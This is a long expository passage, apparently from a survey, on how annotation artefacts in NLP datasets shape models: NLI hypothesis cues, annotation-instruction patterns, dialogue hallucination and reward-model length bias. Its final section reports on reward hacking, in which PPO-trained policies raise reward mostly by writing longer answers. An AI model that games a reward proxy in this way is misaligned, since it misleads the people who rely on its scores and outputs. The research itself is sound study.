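| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

A program that only counted words and word sequences in both sentences got 16% of these items right, so the edits hadn't introduced easy new cues. RoBERTa also scored about 75% on 300 edited items from a related task, in which a model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

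These results are good evidence that RoBERTa used the premise, but they don't show that the cues had no effect on it. Its accuracy on the edited SNLI items averages about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, and the 42% is not far above the 33% expected from guessing. That group has only 50 items, so the figure is uncertain, but a low score makes sense because added details were a cue for "neutral" in SNLI. RoBERTa may have learned to follow that cue even when the premise supplies the details. Srikanth and Rudinger accept that artefacts can and do lead to exploitable heuristics, and cite HANS as a demonstration.

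Srikanth and Rudinger's result is consistent with McCoy and colleagues'. A model needs the premise to follow word overlap, so BERT was using the premise when it failed on HANS. Inference requires using the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger say, but a model can use it and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the handwritten edits with an automatic test. They took items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and swapped in a premise from a random other item. "The dog barked" has no bearing on whether "The other men were shuffled around", so the right answer becomes neutral. They then measured how often the model changed its mind. (They had to leave SNLI out, because two random photo captions about "a man" often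 do contradict each other.)

When the premise was replaced with an unrelated one, twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers on 46.9% to 81.8% of items, depending on the model, and kept the old label on the rest. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time. RTE also has weaker hypothesis cues. The best hypothesis-only classifiers beat always guessing the most common label by about 10 points on RTE and about 26 on MultiNLI.

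Strong cues don't always have this effect. On three reading-comprehension datasets, models did well from the question alone, yet models that also saw the passage detected a swapped passage more than 95% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger are therefore right that a partial-input classifier's success doesn't show what a full-input model does. On MultiNLI, though, the full-input models did often rely on the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues also warn that a model relying on word overlap could still fail HANS after passing their test, because random pairs share few words.

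The GPT-3 result is the most interesting for how a model comes to rely on a dataset's cues, because it compares the same model with different numbers of solved MultiNLI examples in its prompt. The version tested was one OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. With no examples, it changed its answer 92.9% of the time. This fell to 66.0% with one example of each label and 62.0% with three of each, even as its ordinary accuracy improved. Making half the examples neutral made little difference, so the mix of labels alone doesn't explain the drop.

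Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have seen the benchmark in training and memorised its labels. Memorisation alone wouldn't explain why it did so well without examples. The examples may have led the model to treat the task as MultiNLI and give the usual answers for MultiNLI items, but the experiment can't separate this from other effects of a longer prompt.

### Newer models on the same kinds of test

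Large models without specific training on MultiNLI do much better on HANS than BERT did. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o on both datasets without giving it solved examples, and it scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. The BERT models they trained for comparison scored 84% and 52%, and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items. HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen parts of it in training.

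GPT-4o may still sometimes mistake word overlap for entailment. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o rejected entailment more often. This lowered its MultiNLI score to 75% but raised its HANS score to 87%. The extra rejections could only have helped on HANS if GPT-4o had previously accepted entailment wrongly in a fair number of cases, which is the mistake that relying on word overlap produces.

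Training a newer model on MultiNLI can also leave it with a milder form of BERT's problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* reports results for a Llama and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MultiNLI. Before the paper's remedy was applied, they got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS items right. Those scores are well above BERT's 4% to 16% but still below the 50% expected from guessing. Because these are different models from GPT-4o, the gap between their scores and GPT-4o's can't be attributed entirely to the training data.

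Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for cues in a different way. They deleted every noun from both sentences and asked eight current language models for the label anyway. Without its nouns, "The man is not holding an instrument" becomes "The is not holding an", which says very little but still contains "not". They then calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

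R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance).

GPT-4o's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 81.5% to about 61%. Chance is 33%, so it kept 56% of its advantage over chance. On ANLI, an inference dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, it kept only 26%. The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. Two versions of OLMo 3, one more than four times as large as the other, kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

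Models often default to one answer when words are deleted, and the researchers corrected for this where they could. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items without nouns. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage, but with the correction it kept 49%.

The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. This is only one model, tested on 400 items per task, so it is too early to attribute the exception to its reasoning.

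Because MultiNLI is old and widely copied, the models might have recognised the damaged items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this against a public collection of training text for the OLMo models. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises there and more than 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, whereas recognition would predict a larger share for MultiNLI. The four models they could run themselves also handled the damage no better when an item's premise was in the collection. At least for the three models that did best on MultiNLI, the damage had the least effect on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve. Those items lost this advantage when the researchers deleted function words such as "not" instead of nouns.

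This is evidence that current models can use MultiNLI's cues, but it doesn't test whether they follow those cues when the cues conflict with the correct answer. A person who had to label "The is not holding an" would probably guess contradiction too. GPT-4o's 82% on HANS is better evidence of what such a model does when it has both sentences in full. On that evidence, large models without special training on MultiNLI mostly no longer use the crude overlap rule.

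### Language models as writers of inference pairs

Models can also reproduce annotators' habits when they write. Proebsting and Poliak had three language models write SNLI hypotheses from the annotators' instructions, and the labels were even easier to guess than in the original. Proebsting and Poliak also tested each hypothesis-only classifier on the other writers' hypotheses. The table gives the accuracy of the BERT-based classifiers, in per cent.

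| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI annotators | Tested on Llama-2 70B | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI annotators | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 70B | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Every classifier scored well above chance on every writer's hypotheses. The one trained on hypotheses written by people correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, a higher share than for those written by people.

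Many of the words that give away the label also do so in SNLI. "Sleeping", for example, signals contradiction in SNLI, as it does in 91% of its occurrences in GPT-4's hypotheses and 82% in Llama's. "Cat" also signals contradiction in both models' hypotheses, at 90%. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "outdoors" signals entailment (97%) and "friends" signals neutral (94%). Other words are specific to one model. Llama often contradicted a caption by introducing a "celebrity", and Mistral often used "may" and "could" in its neutral hypotheses.

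One explanation is that the models had learned from existing inference data how such items are usually written. "Sleeping" and "cat" don't occur in the instructions' sample item about the two dogs, so the models can't have copied them from there. They didn't copy whole hypotheses from SNLI either. The word overlap between a model's hypothesis and the human one for the same caption and label averaged about 20%, and Proebsting and Poliak read thousands of examples and found that the content generally differed. But the models could have learned how SNLI hypotheses are usually written without reproducing them.

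The other explanation is that the instructions lead any writer to the same shortcuts. The original annotators hadn't read SNLI, and they still arrived at "sleeping" and "cat". The 88% could also arise without learned habits, because the models' hypotheses are so repetitive. A simple classifier using ten words got more than 60% of the labels right for each of the three models. If GPT-4 takes the common shortcuts more consistently than people do, a classifier that relies on those shortcuts will label GPT-4's hypotheses more accurately than people's.

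A model that had never seen SNLI would help separate the two explanations. Proebsting and Poliak tried to include models with public training data so they could check whether it included SNLI, but OLMo-7B-Instruct, Dolly and GPT-J couldn't write accurate entailed hypotheses.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write hypotheses for sentences from new Wikipedia pages under two sets of instructions. The first set was MultiNLI's annotation instructions, with some of its training pairs as examples. The second ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results, and the researchers kept 168 MultiNLI-style items and 148 of the others, all with labels that the volunteers agreed on. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight models in the main experiment kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than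 on the others, but the difference reversed when they deleted function words instead, as would happen if those words carried the cues.

The same two models wrote both sets, so the difference must come from the instructions and examples in their prompts. This favours the second explanation, at least in showing that models don't use these cues under every prompt. It doesn't rule out the first, because an explicit ban could also override a learned habit, and because the MultiNLI-style prompt contained real pairs to imitate. A third condition with the plain instructions and no examples would have been more informative.

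Neither study tested how models rate hypotheses written by others. The results therefore show that models reproduce the cues in their own hypotheses, but not that they would rate a contradiction lower for lacking such a cue.

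## Patterns that came from the annotation instructions

Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the sample item about two dogs had influenced SNLI's annotators, but their only evidence was that the annotators' writing resembled it. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found similar resemblances in 14 later datasets, mostly for question answering. They also ran a small experiment to test whether sample items cause these resemblances. If they do, the researchers who set the task can introduce an artefact before annotators start writing.

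### From sample questions to datasets

Parmar and colleagues had the original annotation instructions for all 14 datasets, most with six to 19 sample items. They read the samples by hand, noted recurring runs of two or more words, and merged near-duplicates. They called the most frequent run the dataset's "dominant pattern" and searched the dataset for it by string matching. Some of the results are below, in per cent. "Is" stands for any auxiliary verb, such as "was", "did" or "would".

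| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Sample items | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the (full, real, first, last) name" | 36.4 | 57 | 60 |
| MC-TACO, event duration | "How long is" | 100 | none | 87.6 |
| DROP | "How many" yards, points, years, touchdowns, etc. | 70 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HotpotQA | "(In, Of, From) which/what is" | 87.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| QASC | "What is" | 57.1 | 49.3 | 47 |
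| MultiRC | "What is" | 14.3 | 38.4 | 41.5 |

On average, the dominant pattern occurs in 72.7% of a dataset's sample items and in about 60% of the items that annotators then wrote. The 72.7% is a little high because it counts MC-TACO's five question types as separate entries, each at 100%. With MC-TACO counted once, the average is about 65%.

Quoref is meant to test coreference, which means working out who or what an expression such as "she" or "the captain" refers to. Four of the 11 sample questions in its annotation instructions asked for a name, and so did well over half of the questions annotators wrote. Testing coreference doesn't require asking for a name, since a question about what the captain did next, or where she was born, can depend just as much on knowing who the captain is.

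MC-TACO tests common sense about time. Annotators saw three sample questions about how long events last: how long Jack played basketball, how long he did his homework and how long it took him to get a visa. All three contain "how long did", and 87.6% of the duration questions in the dataset begin with "how long" followed by an auxiliary verb.

Annotators may have written "how long" because it is the usual way to ask about duration in English, not because they saw it in the samples. "What is" is an even more common way to start a question, and only one of MultiRC's seven samples began with it, so the samples are unlikely to explain why about 40% of the dataset's questions have it. Parmar and colleagues reply that a duration question can take other forms, such as "What is the duration of". They also point out that QASC and HotpotQA both require a reader to combine several facts, yet each has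 a different dominant pattern, which matches its own instructions. This comparison supports their explanation, but the two datasets differ in other ways too. Measuring the samples' effect would require collecting questions with the samples removed from the instructions.

### The same instructions without samples

Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students in language processing each write five questions from MC-TACO's duration instructions and five from Quoref's. One version of the instructions included the sample questions and another left them out.

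When students were given the samples, 68% of their duration questions used the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% without them. For Quoref, 32% of the questions asked for a name with the samples and 8% without. Students also used fewer different patterns with the samples, four instead of ten for duration and five instead of nine for coreference.

This comparison, which is missing from the work on SNLI, supports the suspicion that samples steer writers. But the study is small. The percentages are consistent with 50 questions per version, and five questions by one person are not independent. Ordinary English also accounts for a good part of the "how long" questions, since 38% of them appeared with no sample to copy. The name questions in Quoref look much more like a product of the instructions. But the share of name questions in the real Quoref is nearly twice that in the questions students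 wrote with samples, so something else may have added to the effect, perhaps paid annotators' incentive to reuse a form that works.

Giving annotators more samples may not be enough. Quoref's instructions had 11 samples, yet it was one of five datasets in which the dominant pattern was more common in the annotators' work than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied samples, and suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool of diverse examples.

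### Models that had seen only one form of question

To test how the patterns affect models, Parmar and colleagues divided seven of the datasets into items with and without the dominant pattern. They trained models only on the items with the pattern and tested them on both kinds. For six datasets they used two sizes of T5, a language model from Google. For DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, they used NumNet+, a model designed for numerical questions. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the model's answer matches the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

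NumNet+ scored 75.7 on DROP's pattern items and 31.8 on the rest. This is by far the largest gap, and it strongly affects the average for the smaller ("base") models. The larger ("large") models have no DROP result, so the table also gives the base average without DROP, calculated from the published scores.

| Training data | Models | With the pattern | Without it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
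| Pattern items only | Base, seven datasets | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Pattern items only | Base, without DROP | 52.6 | 44.0 | 16% |
| Pattern items only | Large, without DROP | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| All items | Base, seven datasets | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| All items | Base, without DROP | 53.2 | 48.0 | 10% |
| All items | Large, without DROP | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

The DROP result is less alarming than it looks. Every pattern item in DROP is a "how many" question, so a model trained only on those items has seen only numerical answers and unsurprisingly does badly on questions that need another kind. After training on the whole dataset, the same model scored 76.0 on the pattern items and 78.9 on the others. The instructions had made "how many" questions common, but the training set still had about 29,000 questions of other forms, which was evidently enough for the model to learn to answer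 them.

Developers normally train on all the data, so the lower half of the table is closer to practice. The gaps there are much smaller, and some of what remains may come from items that are harder for unrelated reasons. Quoref is the main exception. With full training, T5-base scored 86.7 on questions that ask for a name and 73.1 on the others. Its overall score would be about 81, which describes neither kind of question well. (T5-large has exactly the same two Quoref scores, 92.1 and 81.1, in both experiments, so one pair may be a copying error.)

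Parmar and colleagues conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to these patterns. Their results for the language model BART support this less well, because its smaller and larger versions had almost the same relative drop after training on all items, 10.5% and 10.4%.

None of these experiments is a conflict test, because "What is the name" doesn't favour a particular answer in the way that "nobody" favours a label in SNLI. The pattern narrows the range of questions, so a model may learn a narrower task than the dataset's makers intended. The overall test score can't reveal this, because the same instructions shaped the test set.

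### One annotator's habits

Shared instructions create some regularities, and individual annotators add their own. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for these personal habits in MultiNLI, OpenBookQA (multiple-choice questions based on science facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). One annotator wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and five wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA.

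Their first experiment added a code identifying the annotator to every item given to BERT. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The code should not help a model that is only doing the task. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance, however (p ≈ 0.12).

Real test items come without such a code, so Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to predict from an item's text which of the five most productive annotators, if any, had written it. They measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of an annotator's items the model finds with how often it is right when it picks that annotator. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five annotators and 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most productive annotator, but it stayed below 0.5 for MultiNLI.

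If a model adapts to particular annotators, it should do worse on examples from annotators who weren't in its training data. Geva and colleagues held out groups of five less productive annotators, trained BERT on everyone else's examples, and compared its accuracy on each group with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was between 12.4 and 23.3 percentage points lower for all five groups. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, but five drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Results on the other datasets were mixed, with accuracy falling for two of the five groups in CommonsenseQA and three in MultiNLI, and rising for the rest.

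New annotators might simply write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the most productive annotators in turn, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's items into the training data, removing other items to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, a few examples from the same person wouldn't help much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MultiNLI. The gains show that the model learns something specific to each person, though this might include the topics they prefer as well as their phrasing.

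In MultiNLI, BERT could hardly identify which annotator had written an example, and training on more of a new annotator's examples helped it little. Yet a hypothesis-only classifier could guess many of the labels. The cues must therefore have been largely common to the annotators, as one would expect if the cues came from the writing task or its instructions.

It also limits the remedy that Geva and colleagues propose, which is to have different people write the training and test items. This reveals habits that vary from person to person. But if all the annotators read the same three questions about Jack, a model that has learned to expect "how long" will do just as well on the new annotators' items.

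### Measuring shortcuts as people write

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and logged their keystrokes and working time. They instructed the annotators to write challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone, and collected 1,225 questions.

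The researchers then calculated several signs of low effort for each annotator:

- little time spent, or little text typed;
- the correct answer entered as the first of the four options;
- a correct answer taken from the first or last sentence of the passage;
- heavy word overlap between the annotator's own questions;
- long stretches of wording copied from the passage.

Any of these can appear in a single question without the annotator having taken a shortcut. A practised writer may work quickly, and any writer will sometimes put the right answer first. To see whether the measures reflected a general tendency to take shortcuts, Malaviya and colleagues gave annotators versions of the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. Among the 49 people who took it, scores correlated moderately with the measures, and most strongly with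 a single index that combined them.

They also built models that relied on shortcuts. One was given no passage and answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Another was given only the first and last sentences of the passage and got 56.0%. These models did better on questions by annotators who scored high on the shortcut measures. The same trend appeared, for all but the first-or-last-sentence measure, in 1,982 questions that other researchers had collected for passages from many sources. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions than for averages over each annotator's work.

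The effect on ordinary training was modest. Malaviya and colleagues trained a model on questions by the third of annotators who scored highest on a measure, then tested it on everyone else's. For the combined index, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% after training on the same number of questions by randomly chosen annotators. Accuracy dropped by 0.6 to 3.5 points for six of the seven measures and did not drop for word overlap. When the data was split by annotator at random, accuracy was less than a point lower than when the split ignored authorship, so this dataset has little of the problem that Geva and colleagues found in OpenBookQA. One possible reason is that no annotator was supposed to write more than 32 questions, so they had little time to develop a routine.

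Why people took shortcuts remained unclear. The measures didn't correlate significantly with the length of the passage, the number of names in it, or the number of questions the annotator had already written. The study does show that an explicit request for hard questions, with no complaint about the samples, didn't prevent easy ones.

### Chatting with Wikipedia open

When annotators write whole replies, their instructions can influence what a model later claims about itself. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers for conversations about topics such as Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One played a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". The aim was to train a model to replace the wizard.

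Before each reply, the wizard saw Wikipedia paragraphs that might be relevant. The wizard then chose one sentence to draw on, or chose to use none, which happened 6.2% of the time. The instructions told wizards that they were "eager to discuss a topic" with the person they had just met. The instructions also told them to inform their partner, to avoid merely parroting the source, and to present what they knew in a fun and engaging way if possible.

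People who follow such instructions talk about themselves. One apprentice was afraid of sharks and asked whether the wizard surfed. The wizard had a sentence explaining what surfing is, but began the reply with "I absolutely love to surf". That is a friendly answer and may well be true when a person gives it, but a chatbot that learns to give it is making something up.

Researchers call this hallucination, a term that usually means a model's false or unfounded statements. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) uses it for any content that the chosen source text doesn't support, including true statements, opinions and personal experiences. The study excluded replies for which the wizard had chosen no source. Two linguists judged 200 of the rest and found that 19.7% were entirely unsupported and 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content,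 62.0% in total. Four trained crowdworkers judged another 4,000 and put the total at 74.4%. In two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the linguists found totals of 66.5% and 63.9%.

About half of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia that weren't supported by the source disclosed thoughts, feelings or experiences. Dziri and colleagues blame weak incentives to stick to the source, and the request to be eager and engaging could also have encouraged such replies. This explanation is a plausible reading of the instructions, but nobody has tested it by running the conversations again with different ones.

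It is also debatable whether the personal remarks were unintended. Dinan and colleagues noticed that both speakers mixed facts with personal feelings, and didn't treat it as a fault. Their retrieval models picked replies from the training data, so they could repeat an annotator's remarks about their own life word for word. In one sample conversation, a reply from such a model includes a claim to own a Kindle. The researchers judged their models partly by how much people liked the conversation, which would hardly penalise such remarks. The remarks look like an artefact if the standard is that a reply must be supported by its source. A later section considers whose standard counts in such cases.

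### Did the models go further than the people?

Dziri and colleagues trained three models on the dataset and had the same two linguists judge 200 replies from each. The models were GPT-2, a general language model; DoHA, which processes the source and the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added codes that steer it towards objective text that the source supports. The figures are percentages of replies.

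| Replies by | Entirely unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 3.6 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 7.1 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |

GPT-2's total hallucination rate was 19.2 points higher than the annotators', and it produced entirely unsupported replies more than three times as often. (Dziri and colleagues' text gives 19.2 points as the rise in "full" hallucination, but their table shows a rise of 46.3.) When asked what it thought about cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and added "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now". Its total was also about 15 points above the annotators' on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

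DoHA's 6.5-point excess could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. CTRL went beyond the source much less often than the annotators did, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative. Many of these copied large parts of the source text without responding to what the other person had said.

The comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-2's behaviour came from the dataset. GPT-2 had already been trained on internet text, where people constantly talk about themselves, so it might have invented a photography career even without training on the wizards' replies. Dziri and colleagues list this among several possible causes, along with how they sampled the models' words, and leave them for others to test.

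A better test is to train the same model on a corrected version of the data. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers create one by editing part of Wizard of Wikipedia. Annotators had to treat the wizard as a bot, remove anything the source didn't support, paraphrase the source without copying it, admit ignorance where it had no answer, and keep the conversation going. They changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. In the edited surfing conversation, the wizard says that a virtual bot can't surf, then gives a fact about surfers and waves.

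In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful to the source. In the researchers' larger audit of the original dataset, 20.9% of replies were faithful and 71.4% had unsupported content. They then trained T5 on each version and had people judge 200 replies from each model. T5 gave unsupported replies 55.8% of the time after training on the original data and 23.2% after training on the edited data. The starting model was the same, so the difference must come from the training data. The edited dataset was about a third of the size of the original, so T5 is unlikely to have improved just by seeing more examples.

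Trained models don't always go beyond the source more often than annotators do. GPT-2 did on all three datasets, but T5's rate of 55.8% is below every estimate for the original annotators. However, T5 also produced unsupported replies in 23.2% of cases after training on data where the rate was 5.6%. Different people judged the two sets of replies, so the gap is approximate, but it is too wide for the remaining errors in the data to explain alone. A model can evidently have some of this behaviour before this training, or acquire it in some other way.

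FaithDial may have introduced an artefact of its own. Dziri and colleagues used it to train a "critic", a classifier that decides whether a reply is faithful to its source. The unfaithful examples were all original wizard replies, while the faithful ones were mostly replies that the new annotators had edited. A critic could therefore do well in part by recognising the editors' style, including phrases about being a bot. On conversations from the original test set, the critic flagged as unfaithful 57.9% of the replies by T5 trained on the original data and 7.7% of those by T5 trained on FaithDial. Human judges flagged 48.0% and 24.2%. The improvement was larger in the critic's ratings than in the human ratings on all four test sets where the researchers compared them. They didn't test whether style was the reason, for instance by giving the critic unsupported replies written in the editors'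 style.

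## Length in preference data

Like the FaithDial critic, reward models rate text that others have written, and length is probably the best-studied cue in their training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that people might pick the longer of two answers because complex answers are hard to assess and length looks like thoroughness. The preference for longer answers is usually small. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers in human preference data were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and length alone could not separate the two.

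A small preference for longer responses in the labels can have a large effect on the final model. Singhal and colleagues traced length from the labels to the reward model to the language model trained with it.

### Three datasets and their reward models

Of the three datasets in the study, only WebGPT can show a habit of paid annotators, because it is the only one they labelled. They compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a site for technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and nobody compared the results.

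Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. They had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward for each set of eight. They then averaged the correlations over all prompts. A correlation of 1 means that reward rises with length in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

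| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | hired annotators | upvotes | the prompt that produced each answer |
| Pairs used, approx. | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average answer, tokens | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

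On WebGPT, picking the longer answer matches the annotators' choice 55.7% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. Both can be true because the first figure measures how well length predicts the annotators' choices, while the second measures how closely the model's scores follow length. A correlation of 0.72 means that about half of the variation in the scores goes along with length (0.72² ≈ 0.52), but it doesn't show how strongly the model prefers long answers. A reward model that added a thousandth of a point per token and ignored everything else would have a correlation of 1.

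So the high correlation suggests that the reward model learned to score answers by little besides length, though it doesn't show that the model favours length more than the annotators did. On WebGPT, the model was only six points more accurate than the rule of picking the longer answer, which also suggests that it learned little else. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate than the first.

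Whether a reward model favours long answers depends on its training data. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's harmlessness preference data, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, and optimising a policy with it didn't make answers longer. A refusal is short and usually harmless, so annotators who judge harmlessness will often prefer the shorter answer.

### Confident predictions

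To see how the preference for length arises, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data. From the second pass on, they recorded the model's score for the preferred answer in each training pair minus its score for the rejected one. The average of this difference is the model's confidence, which is positive when the scores agree with the label and negative when they disagree.

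For most pairs the confidence stayed close to zero, meaning the model learned little from them. When the researchers grouped the pairs by confidence, the share in which annotators preferred the longer answer rose steadily from the lowest-confidence group to the highest. Annotators had mostly preferred the longer answer in the pairs the model got confidently right and the shorter one in the pairs it got confidently wrong, so the model had mostly scored the longer answer higher in both groups. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

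Pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer test whether the reward model follows the labels or length. The model got many of these pairs wrong, even though it had trained on them, with their labels, several times. Some of the labels will be wrong, since people often disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. But random labelling mistakes would explain why the errors track length so closely only if the longer answer were nearly always better. Annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which is little evidence of that.

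Singhal and colleagues suggest that a fairly small number of "easy" pairs, where length predicts the preferred response, have a disproportionate effect on training. The other pairs have no pattern that the model can readily learn, so they do little to correct its reliance on length.

### How 56% can become 91%

Policy optimisation can then enlarge the lean, as in the earlier example of annotators who split 60/40. Suppose that a reward model takes account only of which answer is longer and reproduces the WebGPT annotators' choices exactly. It then scores the longer answer higher by

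ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.229.

With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.229 / 0.1), or about 9.9. If the model was equally likely to choose either of the two answers before training, it chooses the longer one about 91% of the time afterwards.

This is an illustration in which length is the only feature and the model has only two answers to choose from. With answers of every length available, the average can keep rising. If the starting model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reward rises by a constant amount a per token, the optimum has the same distribution moved up by

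a × σ² / β.

In a made-up example, the reward rises by 0.229 for every 50 tokens, σ is 50 tokens and β is 0.1. The average answer then becomes about 115 tokens longer. A starting model whose answers vary more in length would shift further, because it already gives some very long answers for training to favour.

The size of the effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, which a reward model's accuracy doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, and so have the same accuracy, while one leads to much longer answers than the other.

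### Longer answers after training

Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against each reward model with PPO, a common policy optimisation algorithm, and answers became longer on all three datasets. Before PPO, when asked why adults don't roll off the bed, the WebGPT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote a paragraph that added discomfort, fear of injury, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that not rolling off was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

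Reward also rose, but it may have risen only because the answers were longer. To check, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

In a simple example with two length buckets, short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The non-length gain is zero because neither bucket scores higher than before.

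| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers, and only 2.0% came from other changes. That figure rests on few comparisons, because answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. With three times the penalty for drift, answers averaged only 120 tokens, and the share of the gain not due to length was 15.1%. Stack's share was larger partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the model had less to gain by writing more.

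Rafailov and colleagues' method, which needs no separate reward model, also raised the average length, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. On RLCD, the increase was smaller, from 59 to 68.

If most of the reward comes from length, a reward for length alone might do almost as well. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

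which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They then had simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compare the results with answers from the starting model. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone won 56% of the comparisons, and the one trained with the real reward model won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. With 500 prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

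The judges were language models and may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When it was trained without the penalty for drift, its answers averaged 167 tokens and won 53%.

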